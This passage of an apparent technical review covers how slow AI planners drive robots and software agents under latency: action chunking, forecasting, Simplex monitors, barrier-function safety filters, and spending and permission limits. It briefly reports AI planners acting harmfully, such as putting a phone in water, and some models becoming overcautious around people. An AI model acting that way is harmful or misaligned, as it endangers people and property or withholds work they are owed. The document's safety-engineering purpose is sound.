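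Black, Galliker and Levine tested delays of zero to four steps on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing. Real-time chunking handled delay better than naive switching, averaging, and a method that picks the best of many candidate chunks, and its lead grew with the delay. They then gave a two-armed robot six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, first with a delay of about six steps and then with 100 and 200 milliseconds added. With real-time chunking, the robot worked as fast at the longest delay as at the shortest, while a robot that paused while the model computed its next actions got steadily slower as the delay grew. At the longer delays, averaging made the arms shake enough to trigger the robot's protective stop.

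Real-time chunking also finished sooner after the researchers subtracted the other robot's pauses, so smoother movement probably prevented some mistakes. Its new actions are still based on an image that is 100 to 300 milliseconds old. But the candles, cables and pillows in these jobs stay where they are until the robot moves them, so mainly the robot itself has changed since the image was taken.

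### Practising with delay

The pushing takes extra computation, which adds to the delay. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by simulating the delay in training. The model receives the first few actions of a demonstration, with the number chosen at random from zero to ten, and learns to produce the rest. On a real robot that built boxes and made espresso, this cut the total delay from 135 to 108 milliseconds and worked about as well as the original method. In simulation, it worked better than the original once the delay reached two steps. However, the designer has to guess the range of delays before training.

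A model that sees its own earlier actions may copy them instead of using the camera image, since one action usually resembles the next. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports this problem and lets only the first new actions see the earlier ones, so that the join is smooth but later actions have to depend on the image. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related mismatch: the actions that the robot carries out during the delay were based on an earlier image, so they may differ from what the model would now choose. Its training method teaches the model to choose good later actions even when the early ones were not its own choice.

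### Forecasting the robot and the scene

Another approach is to change the model's input. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) takes the robot's current position and adds the movements it will make during the delay. If the robot is at s₁ and will carry out a₁ and a₂ before the new chunk is ready, the model plans from s₁ + a₁ + a₂. The model still gets the current camera image, because the future scene isn't known yet.

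Tang, Sun and colleagues found that existing models made too little use of the robot's position for this to work. They therefore trained the models on examples that pair one image with several later positions and the correct actions from each. The image alone no longer determines the correct actions, so the model has to use the position. On the throwing and catching tasks, VLASH succeeded 81.7% of the time with a delay of four steps, compared with 51.2% for naive switching. To forecast the position, the researchers ran the simulator forward with fresh random noise, which probably gives better forecasts than adding up movements on a real robot.

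In another VLASH experiment, a robot tried to return a person's table tennis serves. It hit 11 of 20 with VLASH and none with real-time chunking, naive switching or stopping to think. The person's serve is hard to predict, but the ball's flight afterwards is regular and the delay was only a few hundredths of a second.

*FutureRTC* (Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the camera image as well as the robot's position. It adds a small network to an existing model and leaves the model unchanged. The network corrects the position forecast, because real arms don't move exactly as commanded. Then, in the model's internal representation of the image, it shifts the parts that the robot's movement will shift and fills in whatever comes into view. This adds about 3.6 milliseconds to a computation that takes 99 milliseconds.

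To see which forecast matters more, they gave two robot models the true later image, the true later position, or both. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm, and the delay was 20 steps. The table shows success rates for whichever starting point in the chunk worked better.

| What the model received | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Old image, old position | 68.3% | 56.2% |
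| Old image, later position | 67.6% | 15.6% |
| Later image, old position | 95.8% | 16.4% |
| Later image, later position | 96.6% | 77.6% |

For π0.5, nearly all the benefit comes from the image. SmolVLA does much worse with one new input and one old one than with two old ones, because the mismatched pair describes a situation that never existed. VLASH deliberately gives its models such a mixture, which is another reason it has to train them to handle it.

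The action at which the robot starts a chunk also matters. With a five-step delay and true later inputs, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts when the robot began with the first action. The rate fell to 37.2% when it skipped the first five actions, as naive switching does, because it then carried out each action five steps too early. With old inputs, skipping worked better, succeeding in 89.5% of attempts compared with 46.9% when the robot began with the first action. Any system that plans from a forecast should therefore record when each plan is meant to start.

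### Which methods hold up as delay grows

In May 2026, before FutureRTC appeared, Agouzoul's *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* compared four methods: the original and training-time versions of real-time chunking, VLASH, and A2C2. Sendai, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) introduced A2C2 in *Leave No Observation Behind*. It leaves the slow model's chunk as it is, and at every step a small network uses the newest observation to adjust the next action. In Agouzoul's tests, this network took 7 milliseconds, compared with 405 for a whole chunk.

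On the throwing and catching tasks, A2C2 still succeeded more than 90% of the time with a delay of eight steps, while naive switching fell below 40%. The next table shows approximate success rates with SmolVLA on LIBERO, alongside those that Jiang, Zou and colleagues measured with the same model and tasks. Twenty steps last 0.4 seconds, at 20 milliseconds per step.

| Method | Agouzoul, no delay | Agouzoul, 20 steps | Jiang, Zou and colleagues, 20 steps |
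|---|---|---|---|
| Naive switching | 61% | 10–12% | 56% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% | 59% |
| Real-time chunking, trained with delay | 60% | 25% | 59% |
| VLASH | 57–61% | 56% | 62% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% | not tested |
| FutureRTC | not tested | not tested | 69% |

In both studies, methods that only join one chunk smoothly to the next lose most of their advantage at long delays, while methods that use newer information, whether forecast or observed, degrade less. VLASH's 56% is an upper limit, because Agouzoul's version used the robot's true later positions from recorded demonstrations. A2C2 performed best at delays of four steps or more, but Agouzoul tested the methods only in simulation, so A2C2 may not keep its lead on real robots.

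The two studies report very different amounts of harm from delay. Agouzoul ran all 50 actions of each chunk and apparently began with the first one, although the observation was 20 steps old. Jiang, Zou and colleagues ran 25 actions per chunk and skipped those whose time had passed. They also found in their tests that starting an old plan from the beginning is damaging, so Agouzoul's figures probably exaggerate the effect of delay on naive switching.

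### Running more copies of the model

A designer with plenty of hardware might instead run several copies of the slow model and start them at different times. If the model takes 100 milliseconds and the robot acts every 20, five copies started 20 milliseconds apart deliver one action per step. Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, worked out when this helps. They split an agent's loss, compared with perfect play, into three parts:

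- total loss = loss from learning + loss from inaction + loss from delay

Loss from inaction occurs when no decision is ready and the default action runs instead. Running enough copies of the model removes this loss, and the number needed grows in proportion to the model's response time. The loss from delay remains, because every action is still 100 milliseconds old when it takes effect.

The copies have to start at different times. If all five started together, they would finish together, and the robot could use only one of their answers.

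Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues trained neural networks of up to a billion parameters on Game Boy and Atari games that ran at full speed. In Tetris, a single copy of a network with a million parameters or more did no better than random play, while staggered copies scored much higher, even with a billion parameters. In the Atari game Krull, which is predictable, large networks beat human scores despite their delay. In Boxing, where the opponent moves unpredictably, performance fell as the networks grew slower, even though they acted just as often.

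With a language model, the number of copies needed soon becomes impractical. The version of Mario described earlier advances ten frames per second, so a model that takes 25 seconds to answer would need 250 copies to provide an answer for every frame. Each copy would also have to start before the 249 ahead of it had chosen their actions.

Extra copies would help the drifting robot described earlier only a little. At a latency of 19 seconds, even a continuous stream of commands would lower the limit on the robot's correction time from 19 seconds to about 12 seconds (19/1.57).

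### From a tenth of a second to twenty seconds

A language model that thinks for 20 seconds is 200 times slower than these robot models. It can still commit to the actions that will run while it thinks, but 20 seconds is 1,000 steps of 20 milliseconds, and a 50-action chunk would run out after one second. Because a plan must be at least twice as long as the delay, the planner has to supply at least 40 seconds of activity at a time. It can do that with commands such as "go to the lift and wait", but not with individual movements.

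A designer can list the committed actions in a language model's prompt and ask for a plan that begins where they end, since the designer can't use numerical weights to push the model's text towards the old plan. This resembles a warm start and carries the risk Xiaomi's developers found, that the model will extend the old plan without considering the new observation.

Predicting the agent's own future state transfers well, because the harness has a record of the commands it sent to the robot. In the drifting robot example, with a latency of 19 seconds, an agent that tried to remove the whole error with each answer swung from side to side forever, because it ignored the correction it had already ordered. Suppose the agent instead adds that correction to the position it sees and plans from the result. The table shows the robot's distance from the line in metres.

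| Agent | 0 s | 19 s | 38 s | 57 s | 76 s | 95 s | 114 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans from what it sees | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Plans from its forecast | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At 19 seconds, the second agent still measures an error of one metre, but its forecast includes the one-metre correction that is about to start. It therefore predicts zero error at 38 seconds and orders no further correction.

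No forecast of this kind can include a push from somebody else. If a person knocks the robot off the line just after the look at 57 seconds, the agent sees it at 76 and its answer takes effect at 95. Tang, Sun and colleagues give the general rule for the longest wait between a change and a response to it. If computing takes L seconds and running a chunk takes D seconds, then:

- stopping to think: D + 2L
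- computing continuously: 2L

For their robot, D was 500 milliseconds and L was 23, so computing continuously cut the longest wait from 546 milliseconds to 46. A planner that takes 20 seconds and acts for 10 between plans would shorten its longest wait only from 50 seconds to 40.

Forecasts of the scene also get less accurate the further ahead they extend. If the most likely next step happens with probability p, independently at each step, a forecast of n steps is entirely right with probability pⁿ. In Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues' analysis, the loss from delay grows with 1 − pⁿ.

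| p for each 20-millisecond step | Forecast right after 0.1 s | Forecast right after 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.37 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |

A scene that is almost perfectly predictable over a robot arm's short delay can therefore be unpredictable over a slow planner's delay. The table is pessimistic because many changes don't affect the plan, but people and other agents are hard to predict over any long delay. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second and could be anywhere within 28 metres after 20 seconds. Jiang, Zou and colleagues warn that their method may work poorly even at short delays when other agents cause most of the changes in the scene. A falling Tetris piece, a rising lift or an enemy walking at a steady pace is still worth forecasting 20 seconds ahead.

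### Checking the forecast

Since forecasts go wrong, the system needs to notice when they do. Lin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Multi-modal LLM Gaming Performance via Input Prediction and Mishit Correction*, built such a check in December 2025. Despite the title, the test involved a simulated humanoid learning to walk forward in an otherwise empty scene, and no language model. The planner works out three actions and predicts the situation before each one. At every step, the system measures how far the real situation is from the predicted one:

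- If the difference is small or moderate, a small network adjusts the planned action.
- If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system discards the remaining actions and plans again.

Over 500 steps, planning calls fell from 500 to 282, the average computing time per step fell by 25%, and the score fell from 935 to 869. Of the 282 plans, 20 lasted for all three actions, 178 for two, and 84 for only one. The humanoid lost 85% of its score when it carried out all three actions without correction, and 17% when it carried out two. Predictions three steps ahead therefore needed correction even for a body moving alone.

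Robot models have begun to use similar checks. CheckVLA, described in *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), predicts how the camera image should change and repairs the rest of the chunk if the actual change differs greatly. *VLA-Corrector* (2026) also monitors new observations during a chunk and intervenes only when the robot drifts off course.

### A language agent's version

These methods suggest a procedure for language model agents, although none of the studies tested it on such an agent. Suppose a delivery robot has to plan what to do after it reaches the lift, which is 15 seconds away. Its language model usually answers in 20 seconds and nearly always within 30.

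1. The harness chooses the moment when the new plan will start, 30 seconds from now. It uses a long delay from its log, as real-time chunking does, because about half of all answers take longer than the median.
2. It fixes what the robot will do until then, which is to go to the lift, call it and wait.
3. It forecasts the situation at that moment. The robot will be at the lift, the battery will be at 61%, and the lift should have arrived. Ordinary code can calculate most of this. The harness marks anything it can't forecast, such as whether people will be in the lift, as unknown.
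4. The model receives the present observation, the committed actions and the forecast, each labelled with its time. It writes a plan that starts from the forecast and lists the conditions that the plan needs.
5. When the plan is due to start, the harness takes a new observation and tests those conditions.

If the conditions hold, the robot starts with the plan's first action. If it has stopped 20 centimetres from the expected spot, its navigation software can correct for the error. If the lift is out of order, the harness discards the plan and requests a new one based on the actual situation.

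Testing the listed conditions suits a language agent better than the method Lin, Sun and colleagues use, which measures the total difference between forecast and reality. That total, like the staleness score for cached lists, also counts changes that don't affect the plan.

Ending the committed actions with a wait makes the forecast much easier. The robot will be at the lift after 20 seconds, after 30 and after 40, so a late answer is still usable. If it were driving down a corridor, an answer ten seconds late would start from the wrong place. The robot loses some time to waiting, and the wait has to be safe.

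A wrong forecast costs less than one might expect, as long as the check catches it. Suppose each plan takes T seconds to carry out, thinking takes p seconds, T is at least p, and a forecast holds with probability q. If the robot stops and thinks again whenever a forecast fails, the average time per plan is:

- T + (1 − q)p

Stopping to think every time takes T + p. With T = 60, p = 20 and forecasts that hold 70% of the time, preparing the action in advance takes 66 seconds on average instead of 80. If every forecast failed, the two methods would take the same time, and the only loss would be the extra model calls. This assumes that the committed actions stay useful when the forecast fails, which isn't true of a robot that spends 15 seconds driving to a broken lift and then has to drive back.

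When the forecast depends on one uncertain event, such as whether a lift is working, the designer can run two copies of the model, one planning for each outcome. The harness then uses the plan that matches what the robot finds. For a planner this slow, that is probably a better use of extra copies than staggering them. It works only for a few events, because three independent yes-or-no events require eight plans and ten require 1,024.

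## Adding a safety layer that does not wait for the planner

A plan made for a forecast moment is no help if somebody steps in front of the robot while the model is still thinking. Suppose a robot travels at v metres per second and its brakes take b metres per second off its speed every second. If it reacts after r seconds, it needs this distance to stop:

- stopping distance = v r + v²/(2b)

At 1.5 metres per second, with b = 2, the braking itself always takes 0.56 metres. The rest depends on what makes the decision.

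| Reaction time | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s (a short program on the robot) | 0.08 m | 0.64 m |
| 0.52 s (Jev's mean latency) | 0.78 m | 1.34 m |
| 19 s (GPT-6.1-sol's mean latency) | 28.5 m | 29 m |

To stop within two metres, the robot with the 19-second reaction could go no faster than about 10 centimetres per second, while the one with the 0.05-second reaction could go at 2.7 metres per second. Driving slowly is therefore a poor remedy, and the slower-reacting robot needs a safety layer, a simple fast mechanism that can block, alter or replace any action without waiting for the planner. Alfred's collision routine was a hand-made example. Control engineers have since worked out more exactly when such a layer should step in and how much it should change the action.

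### Simplex

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. A complex controller that nobody has been able to verify does the normal work. A simple, verified controller runs as a backup, and a monitor switches between them. Crenshaw (2008) says this combination gives the system the safety of the simple controller and the features of the complex one.

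The monitor only has to determine whether the system will still be within its stability margin after a command, as Sha (2008) explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. It does not have to judge whether the command is a good one, which may be impossible. For a robot driving towards a wall, being within the margin means being in a state from which the simple controller can still recover. The monitor rejects any command that might take the system outside that region and allows all others.

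If the robot's simple controller can only brake fully, it can avoid the wall as long as the distance to it is at least v²/4, where v is the robot's speed. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor calculates where the proposed command would leave the robot one step later, and accepts the command only if the robot could still stop in time from there. At 1.5 metres per second the robot covers 7.5 centimetres per step, so the monitor accepts "keep going" until the wall is about 0.64 metres away, and then it brakes. The check is the same whether or not the command came from a language model, and however long ago it was issued.

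Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is elaborate and new, while its secondary controller is based on control laws that the Boeing 747 had used for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

The designer has to verify that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works despite every fault the designer has planned for. The first condition fails if the language model agent can edit the monitor's settings, and the second may fail if the monitor shares a busy processor with the model.

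### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor lets the robot drive at full speed and then brakes hard. A control barrier function can limit the speed gradually instead. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the system's state x that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must then choose actions for which:

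- dh/dt ≥ −a h(x), where a is a positive constant

The condition allows h to fall quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate of fall approaches zero as h does. A system that starts safe stays safe, because h(t) never falls below h(0) exp(−at), which is never negative.

The filter changes the planner's action as little as possible. If the planner proposes u_p, the filter picks the action u that minimizes (u − u_p)² while satisfying the condition.

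Suppose the robot must stay half a metre from the wall and can set its speed u directly. Then h = D − 0.5, and since D shrinks at the rate u, dh/dt = −u. The condition becomes u ≤ a(D − 0.5), so the filter uses the lower of the planner's speed and this limit. Here is what happens with a = 1 per second if the planner is deep in thought and its last command was to drive at 1.5 metres per second:

| Distance to the wall (m) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
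|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (m/s) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Speed after the filter (m/s) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

The filter has no effect until the robot is two metres from the wall. If the wheels slip and the robot ends up 0.4 metres from the wall, the limit becomes −0.1 and the robot backs away. Ames and colleagues prove the general result that the same condition brings a system back to the safe region after a disturbance has pushed it out.

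The example assumed that the robot could change speed as fast as the filter required. To stay within the limit, the robot has to decelerate at a × u. With a = 1 and a speed of 1.5 metres per second, that is 1.5 metres per second squared, less than the 2 its brakes can supply. With a = 2, the filter would require 3, and the robot would overshoot.

Ames and colleagues deal with limited force by building h from an emergency manoeuvre. For each state, the designer calculates what would happen if the robot started the manoeuvre now, and sets h to the smallest margin it would have along the way. For full braking, that gives:

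- h = D − 0.5 − v²/4

At h = 0, the condition now requires exactly the robot's maximum braking force. The Simplex monitor used the same boundary with half a metre added, so the two methods differ mainly in how they keep the robot within it.

### What the guarantee assumes

*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 survey, lists four ways such protection can fail: the specification is incomplete, the state estimate is out of date, the model of how the system moves is wrong, or no safe action is left. In the example of the robot and the wall, a distance reading that is 0.1 seconds old is wrong by 15 centimetres, and a wet floor that halves the braking force adds 56 centimetres to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second rather than a wall, the person covers 1.1 metres in the 0.8 seconds the robot takes to stop. The robot then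 has to start braking at 1.76 metres instead of 0.64, and the person may still walk into it after it stops.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that barrier functions can fall far short of the proof in practice. It adds one to π0.5, the robot model from the forecasting tests. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the object most likely to get in the way, and other software locates that object and encloses it in an ellipsoid. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid from touching a second one around the robot's gripper. Each correction takes 0.356 milliseconds. In 1,600 simulated attempts across 32 cluttered scenes, the share without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%.

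The gripper provably never touches the obstacle, provided that the ellipsoids enclose both. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to the vision software, which picked the wrong object, got its position wrong or underestimated its size. Others happened because the filter protects the gripper but not the rest of the arm.

The filter can also take a robot into situations its model was not trained on. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, put an obstacle in the path of a real robot arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. The arm hit the obstacle in every attempt without a filter and in none with one, but with the filter it finished few of the tasks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision, out of 20 per task.

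| Training data | π0.5 | GR00T N1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 5% | 40% |
| Varied routes, no obstacle in the way | 65–75% | 70–75% |
| Several ways round an obstacle | 75–90% | 75–90% |

All the versions had the same number of demonstrations, so the difference came from the variety. But varied training did not remove the need for the filter. Without the filter, the π0.5 versions with varied training still hit familiar obstacles in 20% and 35% of attempts at the sponge task, and unfamiliar ones in 50% and 65%.

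The filter raised the success rate in Hu and colleagues' simulation but often lowered it on this robot. In the simulation, a robot that knocked things over often buried the object it was looking for, so avoiding collisions also helped with the task. On the real table, the obstacle blocked the direct route every time, and a model that had learned only that route had not learned what to do once the filter pushed the robot off it. A slow language model can fail in the same way if it isn't told that the robot departed from its commands. The harness should report every intervention to the model and trigger replanning after a long one.

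### Keeping escape routes open during the thinking

A filter can keep a drone from hitting a roof, but it can't tell that the roof is on fire. A language model can, several seconds later. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, were early in combining the two. Their system has three parts:

1. A fast detector turns the camera image into a short description and compares it with descriptions from uneventful flights. If it is less familiar than 95% of those, the detector raises an alarm. This runs about 19 times per second on the drone's own computer.
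2. A slow language model then judges whether the unfamiliar thing is a danger and, if so, which fallback to use, such as landing in a field.
3. A controller of the receding-horizon kind keeps the fallbacks possible in the meantime.

The controller calculates one route to the delivery point and one to each fallback. The fallback routes must be identical for the first K steps, where K is the longest time the model may take. When the alarm sounds, the drone follows this shared stretch and can still reach every fallback at the end of it. The drone usually slows down on the shared stretch without being programmed to, because a fast drone would soon fly past one of the fallbacks.

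In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the fallback that the model chose. It did so in only 23% of flights with an earlier method that planned fallbacks but ignored the model's delay, and in 15% when it looked for an escape route only after detecting danger. This result depends on the model answering within K steps, which Sinha and colleagues set at 1.5 seconds in the simulation. On their hardware, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9. At its average speed of 2.5 metres per second, the simulated drone would fly 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. A drone can hover for that long, but a car on a motorway has no equivalent way to wait. Sinha and colleagues leave open what to do if time runs out, so the designer should decide beforehand which fallback the robot takes when no answer has come after K steps.

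The proof shows that the system can reach the chosen fallback, but not that choosing it was right. In tests on written descriptions of air taxi scenes, GPT-4 called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if one alarm in twenty is a real danger, about two thirds of GPT-4's calls for a fallback would be unnecessary.

Three of the same researchers also worked on *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), in which a drone does its slow reasoning before an emergency. During normal flight, one model picks out possible landing places, which takes about six seconds, and another lists kinds of danger, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. When an alarm comes, the drone uses these stored results. Checking a place against the list takes 0.011 seconds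 and planning a route takes 1.28 seconds, so the drone has to stay safe for little more than a second before it has a route.

The best version of the stored checks was also at least as accurate as asking a reasoning model on the spot. On data from a walking robot at a building site, where a ladder is a hazard only when someone is on it, this version averaged 90% accuracy over safe and unsafe scenes, compared with 87% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Accuracy fell to 66% and 73% with other choices of the software that compares descriptions, so a designer has to test that software on the robot's own surroundings. The landing places and danger zones are also fixed, but conditions there can change. A roof that was empty a minute ago may have people on it now, so the harness should record when it last checked each location.

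### A collision-free way to ruin a phone

Barrier functions for collisions cover only what a designer can write down as distances, speeds and forces. A robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in a bowl of water, as *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the paper's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 did this, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Across six leading models, the share of runs with actual or potential harm ranged from 9% to 77%.

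The first safety check used a general language model, GPT-6 Luna. Each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, which added over three minutes. Jev replaced it, and only has to return a score between 0 and 1 for how safe a proposal looks in the current camera images. The system checks the task before planning starts, each action before it runs, and each critical moment within an action, such as opening the gripper. If a score is at or below the threshold for an action, the robot doesn't carry out that action, and the planner has to plan again from a new observation.

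The harm rate fell for all six models, and four planners had no harmful runs on the physical robot. But there were only 13 physical tasks, so those four planners could still pose considerable risk.

Jev would be too slow to prevent a collision at close range. *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a 2026 survey, makes the same point about larger vision-language models, which can check a robot only about once per second. But a robot holding a phone over a bowl can wait half a second for a check, because the phone stays there until the gripper opens. A designer can therefore put the distance checks in a loop that takes milliseconds and save the checks on meaning for steps that the robot cannot undo.

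The fast loop may become able to apply some safety rules written in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a filter that takes its rule in words and runs in about 43 milliseconds, just within its robot's 50-millisecond control cycle. It meets that limit by switching straight to the safest action it knows, as Simplex does. Finding the safe action closest to the planner's, as a barrier function does, takes longer.

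### Limits for software agents

Sha shows that the Simplex idea works even without a physical system to control. Suppose a programmer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that has been verified. The system starts a timer and runs the fast program, which may rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. If the fast program finishes in time, a short check tests whether the list is in order. If it finishes late or the order is wrong, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, however the fast sorter works, even if it is a person. A reasoning model could plan a day's deliveries the same way, with a check that every parcel is on exactly one van and yesterday's routes as the fallback.

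Quick checks usually cannot show that an agent's work is right, but limits on spending and on the rate of actions still bound the damage. As in the stopping-distance formula, the harm done before anyone reacts is the rate of harmful actions times the reaction time. If an agent sends 300 e-mails a minute and its owner needs ten minutes to notice a mistake, 3,000 wrong e-mails go out. A limit of five e-mails a minute would reduce that to 50.

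A spending limit also needs a braking distance. If 20 copies of an agent can each have a five-dollar job under way, the harness has to stop approving new jobs once they have spent $900 to stay within a $1,000 budget. The harness can also slow the agent gradually, as the barrier function slowed the robot. If h is the money left and a is 0.1 per hour, the agent may spend up to $100 an hour with $1,000 left, but only $10 an hour with $100 left.

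Zhu and colleagues apply the principle of least privilege to permissions. Their planner has no standing right to move the robot, and each approval covers a single task, action or critical step. A software agent can follow the same rule. For example, its permission to delete a named file can expire once the file is gone. If the model thinks slowly, each permission also needs an expiry time, or the agent may use it in a situation the approver never saw.

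The harness must also detect when the planner or the connection to it has failed. In *PhyAgentOS* (2026), an operating system for robot agents, each process sends a regular signal called a heartbeat. If the signals stop, the system cancels the work and shuts it down in a controlled way instead of letting it run on old information. Stopping also takes time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of the order.

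Software limits have an advantage over a robot's because they can check exact values, such as an account balance, rather than estimates, such as a distance judged from a camera image. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that a program can read the exact state of its files and gets a code that reports whether a command worked, while a robot has to estimate both. But a spending limit, like a barrier function, does not check what an action means, so it will let through a cheap, permitted e-mail to the wrong person.

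### Choosing a safe default action

So far, the robot has been able to brake and the software to stop. But stopping is sometimes the dangerous choice. Designers rarely specify whether a robot should hold still, carry on or retreat while its model reasons, according to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026). Here are some illustrative cases:

| Situation | If everything stops at once | A better default |
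|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot in an empty corridor | Little harm | Brake and stay there |
| The same robot in a lift doorway | The lift cannot leave | Roll clear, then stop |
| Drone in flight | It falls | Hover, then land at a reserved place |
| Arm holding a pot of hot soup | It may drop the pot if the power goes | Hold still, then lower the pot onto a clear surface |
| Program moving a customer's account | The account is in neither system, or in both | Finish or undo this account, then stop |

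The equivalent of braking is taking the quickest route to a state where the system can wait. If an account is halfway between two systems, the program has to finish the move or reverse it, and the time this takes is the stopping time. The designer can shorten it by dividing the work into smaller units. A program that moves 10,000 accounts as a single unit in 40 minutes may be 40 minutes from a safe place to stop. If it moves them in units of 100, it is never more than 24 seconds from one.

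The default has to work without the planner and from every state the planner may enter. The Boeing 777 and Sinha and colleagues' drone both follow this rule. Under this rule, a gentler default leaves the planner less freedom. A robot with a two-metre view can drive at up to 2.7 metres per second if it may brake fully, but only 1.4 metres per second if it carries a tray of drinks and may brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared.

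A default also has to last until help arrives. Hovering drains the battery, so the drone needs a second default, landing, and enough reserve charge to do it. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a test of how robot models respond to risk, the right answer is to call a person when damage is continuing, when the robot cannot undo what has happened, or when it has no reliable remedy of its own. If that person usually takes five minutes to arrive, the robot needs something safe to do in the meantime. If a pipe is leaking, closing the valve first is better than standing still.

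A stop command from the slow layer has to pass through the faster ones. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) says that the layers must coordinate the stop so that whatever skill is running ends in a safe state. Hard limits on force and speed, and protective stops, belong below the model so that they work regardless of its output. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* adds that the robot should keep an independent emergency stop. The designer has to check how that stop affects whatever the robot is handling, such as soup.

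### Filters that stop too much

A filter that blocks every action prevents all the harm that actions can cause, but it also makes the robot useless. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a robot has to lift an open bag. It spills the contents without a filter, and with one kind of filter it spills nothing but never lifts the bag. Zhu and colleagues saw something similar in the planners themselves. When real people were near the robot, some models became so cautious that they struggled with tasks they had done smoothly in similar simulated scenes.

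Small error rates add up over a long task. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of safe actions at random, 64% of 50-action tasks will have at least one false rejection. The average is one per task, which adds about 20 seconds if the planner takes 20 seconds to think again. But the errors probably come in runs, as DoReMi's false alarms do, and the planner can then spend minutes proposing actions that the check rejects for the same reason.

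The barrier function in the wall example can also freeze a robot. If the planner keeps commanding it forward, the robot creeps ahead until it is half a metre from the wall, then stays there safely. To get it moving again, the harness has to report to the planner which limit stopped the robot, so the next plan goes round the wall. If the same limit blocks several plans in a row, the harness should call a person.

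Before the robot goes into service, a designer can measure over-caution by running the filter on recordings of safe, successful work and counting how often it would have intervened. Zhu and colleagues report both the share of tasks completed safely and the share in which harm occurred, so readers can tell whether a lower harm rate came from safer work or from less work.

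## Software agents that read, think and then write

Agents that handle email, calendars, shopping and code mostly rely on facts that stay the same for a long time and then change suddenly. A price that an agent read 90 seconds ago is probably still exact, but if the shop has changed it, it could be wrong by any amount. By contrast, a robot's measurement of its distance from a wall gets steadily less accurate as the robot moves.

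Software agents can also undo some of their actions. *Atomix* (2026), which describes a system that controls when an agent's actions become final, gives the example of booking a trip. The agent can get a refund for a flight hold and cancel a hotel booking for a fee, but it can't take back the confirmation email. *Cordon* (2026) can roll back changes to local files, and it delays anything that affects the outside world until the whole set of actions has passed its checks. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback mechanisms in only 27 of 435 works.

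Some software environments can also stay unchanged while the agent thinks. A coding agent can work on its own copy of the code, which isn't affected by changes to the shared version until the agent merges its work. An agent buying from an online shop has no such copy, so prices can change while it thinks, but an outdated price does no harm until the agent pays. Most of the danger therefore lies in a few writes, which are actions that change something outside the agent and may be impossible to undo.

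### An order based on a 90-second-old price

Suppose an agent reads that a part costs $40 and that three are in stock. It thinks for 90 seconds about which supplier to use and then orders the part. Relevant changes, such as a price rise or the last part selling out, come at random, once every 10 minutes on average. The chance of at least one change in t seconds is 1 − exp(−t/600), so the chance that the agent's reading is out of date when it orders is:

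- 1 − exp(−90/600) = 1 − exp(−0.15) ≈ 0.14

About 14 out of 100 such orders would rest on an old price or stock level. With a model that thinks for only 10 seconds, fewer than two would. The agent could also still think for 90 seconds, then read the page again just before ordering. If it orders half a second after that second reading, the chance that the price or stock level has changed in between is about one in 1,200.

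Databases can remove even that chance with a method called optimistic concurrency control:

1. When the agent reads the price and stock, the harness records the version number of that record, say 17.
2. The model thinks for 90 seconds. Other customers can still buy the part.
3. The harness sends the order on condition that the version is still 17.
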